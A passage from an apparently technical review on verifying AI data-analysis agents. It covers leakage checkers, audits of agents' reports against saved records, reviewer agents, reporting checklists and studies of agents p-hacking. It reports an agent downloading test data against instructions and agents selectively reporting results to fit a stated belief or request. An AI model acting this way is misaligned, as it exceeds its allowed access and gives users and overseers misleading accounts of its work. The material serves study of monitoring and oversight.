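1. It extracts the block of code that prepares the data.
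2. A checker agent reads this block and decides whether it leaks.
3. If so, the checker writes a corrected block.
4. The system puts the corrected block back into the program and leaves everything else unchanged.

In one example, the program joined the training and test tables and filled blanks with the medians of the combined data. The checker's version calculated the medians from the training table and applied them to the test table.

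Nam and colleagues also show what happened in one competition, *Spaceship Titanic*, when they switched the checker off:

| | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 0.819 | 0.868 |
| Test accuracy | 0.803 | 0.734 |

The agent had created input columns from the outcome column, which is missing from the test table. Its validation score rose by five percentage points while its real performance fell by seven. This shows how much harm one leak can do, but there are no matching figures for a run with the checker on. The main results also omit how many leaks the checker misses and how often it changes code that was already correct.

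The two examples differ greatly in importance. In Sharma's measurements, filling blanks with a median from all rows barely changed the score on ordinary tables, whereas using the outcome as an input can ruin a model. A count of corrected leaks would therefore be a poor measure of the benefit unless it separated the types.

The checker also sees only the data preparation code. It would miss any later code that chose the model using holdout scores, which would be outside the extracted block. And the block wouldn't show when the hospital learns a patient's length of stay.

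MLE-STAR has a second reviewer that compares the first program with the task description and revises the program if it ignores relevant files. In a competition about materials, the program had loaded the main table but not the files describing each material's atomic structure. Adding them reduced the error from 0.0591 to 0.0559. A guard that inspects operations would not have caught this fault, because the operation was missing.

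### Checking a report against its record

A reviewer can also check a finished analysis by comparing the report with a record of the work. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves a checkpoint after every request to one of its agents. The checkpoint holds the agents' conversations and results, and a version history stores the code and data at that point. Audit agents can search all of this. One form is read-only, and another can run new analyses in a separate folder.

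Queen and colleagues tested the read-only form on reports about classifying variable stars:

1. They took 50 claims from the final report of each of three research systems: DiscoveryAgent, a commercial system called Kosmos, and a general coding agent.
2. They corrupted 25 of the 50, for example by inflating a result, deleting a stated limitation or describing a validation that never took place. They made five versions for each system, with different claims corrupted.
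3. An auditor labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as an alarm.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the auditor, had an F1 of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's reports when it was given the checkpoints and 0.268 when it was given the report alone. F1 combines missed errors and false alarms, but each report has 25 corrupted claims out of 50, so the score still limits how many of each there can be. A score of 0.965 allows at most about two missed errors and two false alarms per report. At 0.268, the auditor caught about four to eight of the 25 corrupted claims, depending on how many sound ones it flagged. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67, which is a good reason to report the two error rates separately.

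Auditors scored lower on the records of the other two systems, partly because the evidence was harder to find. In the Kosmos record, only 3 of 6 auditors noticed that a report had changed a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the true value was in a separate file that the summary only pointed to. One of the coding agent's reports no longer included its warning that the same validation data was used to choose and evaluate the model. All three auditors missed this, although the evidence was in the record, spread across separate experiments. A harness that keeps every log may still be hard to audit if the logs have no useful structure.

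Every planted error in this test contradicted the record. The hospital's AUC of 0.93 would pass because the code printed that number. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't measure scientific correctness.

Audit agents also found some real faults. One traced a set of predictions to test data that the research agent had downloaded despite instructions not to, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers tightened the sandbox and resumed from the previous checkpoint. In a genetics study, an audit showed that the research agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which undermined that round's conclusion.

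### What rerunning the code adds

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), an agent running an OpenAI model chose and carried out five studies of public data in October 2026, mostly about land cover and wetlands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the first draft of each study. The reviewer reran the study with a single command that regenerates every number, table and figure, checked that the plans were written before the results, and searched for earlier work. The research agent then had two hours to respond.

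The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts but still made 40 findings (one critical, 25 moderate and 14 minor). The main ones concerned interpretation. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The critical finding was about whether satellite data helped to match similar wetlands. Control runs with shuffled satellite data had produced changes as large as those from the real data, but the abstract reported the improvement without mentioning this. The revised paper concluded that the study had not established any improvement from the satellite data.

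The research agent adopted 29 findings fully and 11 partly. It might accept whatever a reviewer tells it, so this doesn't prove that all 40 were right. It was able to reject criticism, though, since it had earlier turned down 30 of the 119 points another OpenAI model made in criticising its candidate questions. The effect of the reviews is unknown, because Fujimura didn't run the studies without a reviewer, and the two other models that later rated the final papers didn't rate the first drafts. The reviewer also reran the analyst's own code, which would reproduce any mistake in it.

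FactReview (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) checks the claims in research papers, most of them about machine learning, against the literature, the derivations, the code and the design of the experiments, then tries to run the papers' code. A result counts as evidence only if the dataset, the measure and the model match those in the claim. The system may correct software versions and file paths to get the code running, but it may not alter the experiment. It labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned (the authors might be able to explain the problem) or unverified. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues measured the benefit of running code by testing the system without that step.

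The results for the 28 papers with available code were:

| | Faulty or doubtful claims labelled supported | Sound claims labelled supported |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6.5% | 80.0% |
| No plan linking each run to a claim | 7.6% | 78.2% |
| No running of code | 8.0% | 76.8% |

Running the code stopped FactReview from endorsing about 8 of 510 faulty claims and let it confirm about 22 more of the 680 sound ones. The effect is small partly because only 8 of the 28 papers yielded a usable result. The rest failed because of missing files, software problems, crashes, or results that didn't match the claim. A reviewer working alongside an analysis agent should have fewer such problems, since the code has just run on the same machine, and Fujimura's reviewer succeeded five times out of five.

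Running a system can expose a silent error. FactReview ran one that, according to its paper, generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. It used the instruction "university campus" and then "industrial district", keeping everything else the same. Both runs produced images without reporting an error, but the image generator received identical descriptions each time, so the instruction had no effect on them.

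A reviewer can go further by writing its own analysis. In DiscoveryAgent's genetics study, audit agents wrote new scripts to test the main findings. The central association held up, with an odds ratio of 2.44, down from 2.91. A related finding about drug targets became much weaker when the new script adjusted for how much the databases record about each gene, which the original analysis had not done.

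### Whether two agents are safer than one

The benefit of adding a reviewer depends on whether it is as likely to catch the analyst's errors as any others, whether it looks in the right place, and whether somebody then repairs the fault properly. If all three conditions hold, a reviewer that misses one error in five would reduce 30 wrong analyses out of 200 to 6.

Suppose instead that 15 of the 30 errors come from a misunderstanding that both agents share. The reviewer passes all of those and misses 3 of the other 15, so 18 wrong analyses remain. Tests with planted errors are unlikely to reveal this weakness, because the report still matches the record when both agents share a misunderstanding.

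The evidence on shared errors is mixed. *Confident and Wrong* found that models from different companies often failed silently on the same bug-fixing tasks. But MLE-STAR usually uses one model throughout, and its checker recognised a leak that the same model had written. Some errors seem to be oversights rather than gaps in knowledge, and a narrow question in a fresh conversation may be enough to expose them.

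The review procedure can also matter more than the model. On 60 papers, GPT-5.5 endorsed 30.2% of faulty claims when it reviewed each paper in a single step and 7.2% when it followed FactReview's procedure. Claude Opus 5.0 endorsed 8.5% with the same procedure. This comparison doesn't directly test whether language models miss the same errors, since people wrote most of the papers. If they often did, FactReview might do worst on papers written by AI. It endorsed 8.4% of the faulty claims in those papers, 4.4% in papers accepted by a machine-learning conference and 9.5% in papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. These rates show no clear disadvantage on AI-written papers, although they leave out faults that the human annotators overlooked.

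*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best evidence on whether reviewers check the work and whether anyone fixes the problems they find. It describes teams of nine agents, all using the same Anthropic model, that built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between catching cases and limiting cost.

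With three of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. With the other two, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points. Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve every part of the work. They tried dedicated reviewers, coding agents reviewing each other, and the manager as reviewer, each with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap.

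To find out why, they had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table shows how many more cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, before and after a statistical adjustment for those three behaviours:

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Gain after adjustment |
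|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 32 | 12 |

Testing, noticing and fixing account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Agents in the teams tended to stay within their own part of the job, even when they saw a problem elsewhere. The safety lead was one of the coding agents, but it was responsible for the whole program and could change any file.

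The study has limits as evidence about data analysis. Catching fewer cases saves money, so a lower score reflects a different balance between the two and possibly mistakes as well, and the adjustment can't establish causation. All the reviewers used the same model as the agents they reviewed. Still, the results suggest that a harness should make one reviewer responsible for the final result, not just for separate pieces of code, and should require it to run the complete analysis. The reviewer also needs either the authority to repair faults or an analyst that must respond to it, as in Fujimura's study.

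### Missed errors and false alarms

A stricter reviewer misses fewer errors but objects to more sound work. FactReview makes this choice explicit with a setting for how much evidence a claim needs. The lenient setting requires one of the relevant checks to find enough support, the moderate one requires two-thirds of them, and the strict one requires all. The figures for all 300 papers include two other changes to the system:

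| | Faulty or doubtful claims labelled supported | Sound claims labelled supported |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate setting (the standard) | 6.8% | 77.6% |
| Lenient setting | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| No check of the experimental design | 12.7% | 80.2% |
| Language model applies the final rules | 12.4% | 80.9% |

Moving from lenient to moderate stops about 110 more of the 3,050 faulty claims but withholds support from about 286 more of the 4,033 sound ones, which is between two and three sound claims for each additional faulty one stopped. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the harness handles unsupported claims. If it blocks them all, those 286 sound claims are falsely rejected, which does much more harm than only adding a note that the evidence is incomplete.

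The settings in the last two rows do worse than the lenient setting on both measures, so they are poor ways to make a reviewer less strict. In the standard system, a language model judges each piece of evidence and ordinary code turns those judgements into a label. When the language model was given the complete rules and chose the label itself, it endorsed nearly twice as many faulty claims based on the same evidence.

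Sanayei and colleagues tested a system for reviewing agents on 637 personal-assistant runs with planted faults, each paired with a clean run of the same task. The system caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Before any statement can support a verdict, the system checks it against the file or log entry that the reviewer cites.

At those rates, a reviewer of the 200 analyses above would stop 29 of the 30 wrong ones and about 3 valid ones. If the analyst improved until only 10 were wrong, more than a quarter of the analyses the reviewer stopped would be valid. Error rates would probably be higher in real data analysis, because these verifiers receive a list of specific criteria, such as whether a saved total matches the account, and nobody has such a list for an open question.

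False alarms matter more when the analyst obeys them, as the agent did in Bao and colleagues' tests. A reviewer should therefore have to cite evidence for its objections, so that the analyst or a person can dispute them. In DiscoveryAgent's study with human reviewers, one audit agent withdrew its claim of a numerical error after a participant pointed to the figure behind it.

If a judge gives only scores, a harness can still limit its false alarms. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, do this with a set of past runs that people have labelled as right or wrong:

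1. A judge scores each run after every step.
2. Using some of the runs, the method estimates how much more typical a sequence of scores is of wrong runs than of right ones.
3. For each right run in the remaining set, it records the highest value this ratio reached.
4. It sets the alarm threshold high enough that few right runs would ever cross it.

To be 95% confident that no more than 10% of correct runs will trigger an alarm, the method needs at least 29 correct runs in step 3. For a limit of 5%, it needs 59. With fewer runs than the chosen limit requires, it never raises an alarm. The guarantee holds however many steps a run takes, provided new runs resemble the old ones.

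The method limits only one of the two error rates. A user can choose to limit missed errors instead, but a judge whose scores barely distinguish right from wrong can't keep both rates low. In data analysis, the labels can also be wrong, because the person labelling the past runs may overlook a silent error. The method would then treat that run as an example of correct work.

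## Reporting checklists applied by machine

Open questions about data rarely come with a list for a reviewer agent to check, but scientists have written such lists for their own papers. These reporting checklists set out what a paper must include, such as how many patients took part and how the researchers handled missing values. A harness can give the checklist to the analysis agent when it writes its report, or to a reviewer agent afterwards.

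### What REFORMS and TRIPOD+AI ask for

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for science that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a claim, such as that civil wars are predictable. Nineteen researchers from computer science, social science, biomedicine and other fields started from three earlier checklists and edited the list until they agreed on 32 items. The items cover the study's goals, reproducibility, data quality, preprocessing, modelling, leakage, measures of performance and limitations. For each item, authors give the page or section that deals with it, though authors and referees can decide that an item isn't relevant.

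TRIPOD+AI covers medical models, like the hospital's, that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. To develop it, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*) put 65 candidate items through two rounds of a Delphi survey, in which experts rate items anonymously and see the group's earlier ratings before the next round. The rounds had 170 and 200 respondents, and 28 people then met to settle the final 27 items, which divide into 52 parts. The checklist doesn't mention leakage by name, whereas REFORMS has three items on it.

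Collins and colleagues state that their checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool" and refer readers who want one to PROBAST, which judges risk of bias, the potential for a systematic error in a model's measured performance. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) updated PROBAST in *PROBAST+AI* after three Delphi rounds. The updated tool has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. In *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool, two people independently answered each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. Any "no" or "probably no" about a model's evaluation indicated a high risk of bias.

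For the hospital's model, "days in hospital, counted at discharge" fully meets the TRIPOD+AI requirement to define each input and state when it was measured. But the same input fails the PROBAST+AI check on whether inputs would be available when the model is meant to be used.

### Items for code, language models and experts

Some items need only a calculation, while others need a careful reader or someone who knows the field:

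| What can settle the item | Examples from REFORMS | Examples from TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code, using the data and scripts | Sample size, share of missing data, a script that reproduces every result | Number of participants and outcomes in each analysis |
| A language model, using the report | Whether the report names the population and gives reasons for excluding rows | Whether the report says where to find the study protocol, or that none exists |
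| Knowledge of the field | Whether the data represent the population, whether each input is legitimate | Whether the outcome and the period of prediction make sense |

Many items belong in more than one row. For example, REFORMS includes an item where authors justify that preprocessing used only the training data. A language model can check whether the report contains a justification, but checking whether it is true requires the code.

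Language models can also draw on knowledge of many fields. Kapoor and colleagues describe a commercial model for predicting sepsis that used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, although doctors usually prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis. A capable language model could probably detect that problem. It is much less likely to have information about whether a particular hospital fills in a column when a patient arrives or the next morning.

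### Turning one leakage item into a check

One REFORMS item asks how the authors dealt with dependencies or duplicates between the training and test data, for example by keeping all of a patient's samples on the same side of the split. A harness could turn this into a check with three inputs:

- The rows that the code actually used for training, validation and the holdout
- The column that identifies each patient, or a statement from the hospital that every patient appears only once
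- The report's description of the split

The test compares two sets of patient numbers. If *D* is the set of patients in the training and validation data and *H* is the set in the holdout, it requires:

*D* ∩ *H* = ∅

In words, no patient may appear in both sets. The possible verdicts are:

| What the check finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every row has a patient number and the sets don't overlap | Pass |
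| The sets overlap | Fail, with a list of the shared patients |
| The sets overlap, but the report says the agent split by patient | Fail, and the report is false |
| Patient numbers are missing | Unknown, so ask the hospital |
| The hospital confirms that each patient appears once | Not applicable |

If the hospital's 40 rows come from 25 patients and the agent splits them at random, some patients will almost certainly end up on both sides, and the split will fail the check. The "unknown" verdict matters because without it, the check could pass tables that lack the patient numbers needed to detect this overlap.

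The check can still miss a patient who has two numbers, which can happen when someone merges data sources that share some records. Kapoor and colleagues call the results "Frankenstein datasets". The check can also miss artificial cases, because a patient made by blending two real ones may have a new number or none at all. Kapoor and colleagues cite 21 papers on premature birth that generated artificial cases before the split, which made the test data artificially similar to the training data. The check doesn't cover the days-in-hospital column, which comes under a different REFORMS item.

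The check can also cause a false rejection. If the hospital wants predictions for patients it already knows, training on their earlier visits and testing on later ones may be the right design, but the check would reject it unless somebody had stated that purpose.

### How well language models judge adherence

The largest tests of language models concern older checklists. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen models on 150 published randomised trials, using 37 items from the CONSORT checklist. Two methodologists had already assessed each trial on the same items, and a senior colleague had settled their disagreements. They judged about 70% of the items compliant, 15% non-compliant and 15% not applicable.

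The models recognised compliant items well, with F1 scores of up to about 0.89, but the best F1 for non-compliant items was 0.385. A checker with equal precision and recall would get that score by finding about 326 of the 847 non-compliant items and wrongly flagging about 521 others. Agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was at most about 0.28. The most common mistake was to label missing information "not applicable". For example, when a paper didn't mention changes to the trial's methods, models often gave the item that label, although CONSORT requires a statement either way.

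He and colleagues conclude that the models are not reliable enough to work alone. That seems right for the setup they tested, but the models had to list only the non-compliant and inapplicable items, so any item they overlooked counted as compliant. The paper's headline score, an average F1 of 0.634 for Gemini 2.5 Flash over the three categories, is also doubtful, because the category scores it reports average at most 0.62.

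In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately ten models could check ten systematic reviews, which are studies that collect and assess earlier research, against the PRISMA 2020 reporting checklist. Accuracy was about 79% when the prompt included the checklist and 45% when it didn't. The format of the checklist made no significant difference.

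The models differed greatly in strictness. A typical review in the study reported about 33 of the 53 items and omitted 20. At the measured error rates, three of the models would do this on such a review:

| Model | Omissions caught, out of 20 | Reported items wrongly flagged, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 8 |

The Qwen3-Max rates come from 120 reviews and the others from only ten. GPT-5's results show that a language model can find most omissions, although about a third of its flags would be false. Qwen3-Max repeatedly missed omissions on particular items. For example, it gave credit for the item to all 92 reviews that failed to explain how they tabulated or displayed their results.

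Models can also be stricter than experts. Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors*, tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 17 rheumatology papers, using a checklist for observational studies. Both models agreed perfectly with five human reviewers on simple items such as whether the paper stated its objectives. But Gemini agreed with the senior reviewer less often than chance would predict on how the authors handled patients who dropped out. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that an experienced reader can infer this from tables and flowcharts, while the models look for explicit wording. However, their prompt told the models not to infer missing details, which may explain much of the gap.

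The models agreed more with the senior reviewer than with the authors about whether papers described their sensitivity analyses, which test how much a result depends on particular choices. Bilgin and colleagues note that authors tend to rate their own methods generously, which makes an outside check useful.

The closest test of TRIPOD+AI is in *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), where an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 built three medical prediction models and wrote them up, with a prompt based on TRIPOD+AI. Claude Sonnet and a human evaluator then checked each report against 28 items derived from the guideline. Claude rated the reports 96% complete on average, and the human rated them 82% complete.

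If every item counts equally, Claude found about 3 gaps in the three reports and the human about 15, so Claude missed at least 12 of the human's. It accepted code "available upon request" where the human wanted a public copy, and it often overlooked faults in figures. Kim and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.70, but kappa could be at most about 0.3 with averages this far apart, so the averages may weight some items more than others. With only three reports and one human evaluator, the study provides little evidence of how much Claude and a human would differ elsewhere.

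No test of language models on REFORMS appears to have been published. The CONSORT and PRISMA tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better.

### A complete report of a flawed study

It is tempting to treat a complete report as a sign of a sound analysis. For that to work, a flawed analysis would have to leave some item impossible to fill in. The hospital's agent could answer these TRIPOD+AI items fully and truthfully:

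| Item | The agent's answer | Fault in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | To predict on arrival who will need intensive care | None |
| Inputs, and when someone measured them | Days in hospital, counted at discharge | Nobody knows the value on arrival |
| Missing data | Two blank pulse readings, filled with the average of all 40 patients | The average includes the holdout |
| Use of the data | 24 patients for training, 8 for validation and 8 for the holdout | None |

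The report is complete, and the model is still useless.

Completeness is poor evidence that an analysis is sound, but it gives reviewers details that help them find faults. Here, anyone who compares the model's purpose with its input will see that they conflict. No reader could have noticed this if the report had said only that the model used "routine clinical data". A harness could follow the reporting checklist with PROBAST+AI's questions, which cover the quality of the work itself.

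This reply assumes that the answers are true. An agent can write that it prepared the data after the split when its code prepared it before, and a language model that reads only the report would probably mark the item as complete. People also make empty statements. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% of those authors did not share it. For any item that code can test, the harness should compare the answer with the scripts and data.

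A checklist may do more good before the analysis than after it. Reports from Kim and colleagues' system often lacked tests on data from elsewhere and calibration results, which show whether predicted risks match what happens. An agent can't honestly report a test it never ran, but seeing the item in advance might prompt it to run one. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that reporting guidelines can serve as checklists at the design stage. Before the agent writes any modelling code, a harness could have it state when each column's value becomes known.

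### Whether checklists have changed practice

The most encouraging figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted in 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce the results. The share rose above 75% after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, although sharing remained optional. There was no comparison group, so the checklist may not have caused the whole increase.

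TRIPOD+AI has shown little effect on reporting so far. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* compared 214 abstracts on prediction models in orthopaedic surgery from before the guideline with 308 from the 18 months after it. The share reporting the numbers of both participants and outcomes rose from 33% to 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the 522 abstracts met all four of the study's criteria. However, abstracts leave out much of what full papers report, and authors had probably written some of the later abstracts before the guideline appeared.

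Full papers also omit many checklist items. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* reviewed 53 studies and found that those using machine learning met 28% of TRIPOD+AI on average, while those using conventional statistics met 38% of the older TRIPOD. The scores come from different checklists, and many of the studies probably predate TRIPOD+AI, so they don't show that the new guideline failed. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* reviewed seven studies and found 59% adherence.

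All these figures measure what authors report or share, so they don't show whether the analyses contain fewer errors. An experiment could test this by giving the same flawed datasets to agents with and without a checklist and counting the errors in their code.

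## Sound analyses that were selectively chosen

Guards, gates, reviewers and checklists are meant to catch flaws in an analysis, but an agent can also mislead people with a sound one. Suppose the hospital's manager hopes that the new admission procedure shortens stays. The agent can compare means or medians, include or leave out patients who died, adjust for age or not, and measure the stay from arrival at the hospital or from arrival on the ward. A competent analyst could defend either option each time. Six such choices give 64 different analyses. If only three of them show a significant drop and the agent reports just one of those three, its code is correct and the number is real, but the result is weak evidence that the procedure shortens stays, because 61 other defensible analyses showed no significant drop.

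In selective analysis, every path from the data to a result is defensible, but the analyst picked the reported path for its result. Checking individual steps can find an error but not selection, because selection depends on what other analyses the analyst tried or would have tried, and the finished analysis doesn't record those.

P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until something is significant, then reporting only that result. It can happen without any intent to deceive. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken used the phrase "garden of forking paths" for the many analyses that a dataset allows. An analyst who runs only one of them can still get a misleadingly significant result if different data would have led to different choices.

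### Opposed beliefs and the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent's stated beliefs affect which analysis it reports. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, such as a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws and one who wants looser ones. Both personas included the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither mentioned p-hacking or a desired result.

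Each persona went to 20 separate agents, all running Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. An agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, reviewing earlier results before choosing the next ten. It then picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. A search took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

The two personas reported systematically different results on all four questions. On the immigration question, 42 human research teams with known views had analysed the same survey data. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, pro-immigration teams estimated a change in support for welfare that was, on average, 2.8 percentage points higher than anti-immigration teams did. The gap between the agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. The agents' gap in statistical significance was about nine times the human one.

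The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The personas still disagreed by 0.8 points, a gap two-fifths as large as the one on the real data.

Because the harness logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see where the disagreement arose. In the first round, the two personas got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they explored different models, and diverged further when each agent selected its main finding. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on every question.

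The choice of how to measure immigration mattered especially. Models that used the number of foreign-born residents mostly gave negative results, while models that used recent migration flows tended to give positive ones, and pro-immigration agents used flows more often. The agents also treated similar evidence differently. After a simple regression gave small negative estimates, an anti-immigration agent took them as a finding. A pro-immigration agent saw much the same estimates, attributed them to differences between countries and decided to adjust for those differences. The adjustment is standard and sensible, and across all the agents' models it made a positive result slightly less likely, so the bias lay in which result prompted the agent to keep looking.

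### Why review passed both sides

All these gaps come from reports that had passed a review. Another agent first criticised and repaired each analysis. A reviewer running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then read a summary of the outcome, sample, controls and model, and judged whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis. The reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposed personas.

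People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the analyses by the same standard, with three people reviewing each. In 31 cases (78%), a majority passed the analysis. The AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40 (70%), but this is weak support for the AI reviewer, because two reviewers passing analyses at random at about these rates would agree on 60% to 70%. The human reviewers also didn't agree closely with one another. Some of the passed analyses may therefore contain real errors, though the errors would have to be numerous and unevenly spread across the personas to explain why the results lined up with the personas.

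The difficulty applies to any check on a single finished analysis, because such a check only tests whether the result is valid given the steps that led to it. If an agent runs 100 valid tests where there is no effect, about five will be significant at the 0.05 level. Any of those five could have a clean split, satisfied assumptions and a complete checklist, and rerunning its code would reproduce the result. An error budget would count all 100 tests, but only if the agent can't run any outside it.

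A reviewer that sees the whole search is better able to detect selective choice. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), an AI auditor read the full transcripts of 4,946 analyses by four models on three datasets. It rejected 57% of runs by agents told to search for support, compared with 23% of runs by agents given neutral instructions. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the difference between these agents' conclusions but did not remove it.

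### Beliefs and instructions

It is less clear how easily an agent adopts this behaviour. Miao and colleagues describe their personas as stating only a belief, but the prompts also told each agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible, and every round began with a reminder to recall its perspective. The agents also had to fit 100 models and report one, which made selective reporting likely.

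Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave newer models the same immigration question with a lighter touch. They added one opening sentence stating an anti-immigration belief, or instead told the agent to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. The table shows how many of 20 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis:

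| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The stated belief barely changed the average estimates, and the small rises in the table could be chance. Bertran and colleagues also found that belief alone had a modest effect, but support rates differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and agents encouraged to p-hack. The risk is therefore probably small when a user mentions an opinion in passing, but it is large, at least with some agents, when a user keeps asking for a better result.

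The share of Claude Code's verdicts that declared support rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely changed. The difference lay in how it drew conclusions from the estimates, so checking its regressions would not have revealed the problem. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of the 20 plans contained a rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the instruction to select, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support.

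### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among the results that other acceptable analyses of the same data would give. They call this the m-value, short for "multiverse value". If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random, then:

m = 2 × the smaller of P(*T* ≤ *t*) and P(*T* ≥ *t*)

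A p-value is based on how the result of the same analysis would vary with new data, whereas an m-value is based on how the result varies across different analyses of the same data.

Suppose the hospital's agent reports that the new procedure shortened stays by 1.5 days, with a p-value of 0.01. Other agents then produce 200 acceptable analyses of the same table:

| Change in length of stay | Number of analyses |
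|---|---|
| Shorter by 1.5 days or more | 4 |
| Shorter by at least 0.5 but less than 1.5 days | 46 |
| Less than 0.5 days either way | 120 |
| Longer by 0.5 days or more | 30 |

Only 4 of the 200 analyses show a drop at least as large as the reported one, so m = 2 × 4/200 = 0.04. If the agent had reported a drop of 0.5 days, 50 analyses would have shown a drop at least as large, and m would be 0.5. The drop the agent actually reported is significant but fragile, because most other reasonable analysts would not have found it.

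Agentic Bootstrap is the procedure for producing the comparison set:

1. A language model writes personas with opposed beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data, and the harness logs every model they fit.
3. A reviewer removes analyses with major errors.
4. Code calculates the m-value of the reported claim from those that remain.

For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 models for about $100 in total, and 4,392 of the models survived. The middle 95% of effect estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. For this question, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents, and a reader could not have learned this from an ordinary confidence interval.

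Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If these were random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would fall below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human teams' fell below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. The same pattern could also arise if people simply analyse data differently from agents, and about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

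### Whose analyses set the standard

An m-value depends entirely on which analyses are in the comparison set and how much weight each kind gets. Here an AI reviewer decided which analyses were acceptable, and its agreement with human experts was modest. In Agentic Bootstrap, the weight of each kind of analysis depends on how often agents happen to choose it.

Agents tend to favor particular methods. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude Code agents studied trends in a stock market fund. To measure market efficiency, 87% of those running Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, while all of those running Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio. Whether a result looks typical or extreme could therefore depend on which model's analyses it is compared with. None of the agents used relative changes from one period to the next, a common choice among people.

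Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, compared GPT-5.2 with 164 human teams and found that it used a narrower range of methods. On complex questions, its estimates were also systematically shifted from the human teams' estimates, though Huang and colleagues don't assume that the teams were right. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the agents' models of the immigration data with 342 models from human teams, and no agent's model matched a human one on all 174 recorded choices.

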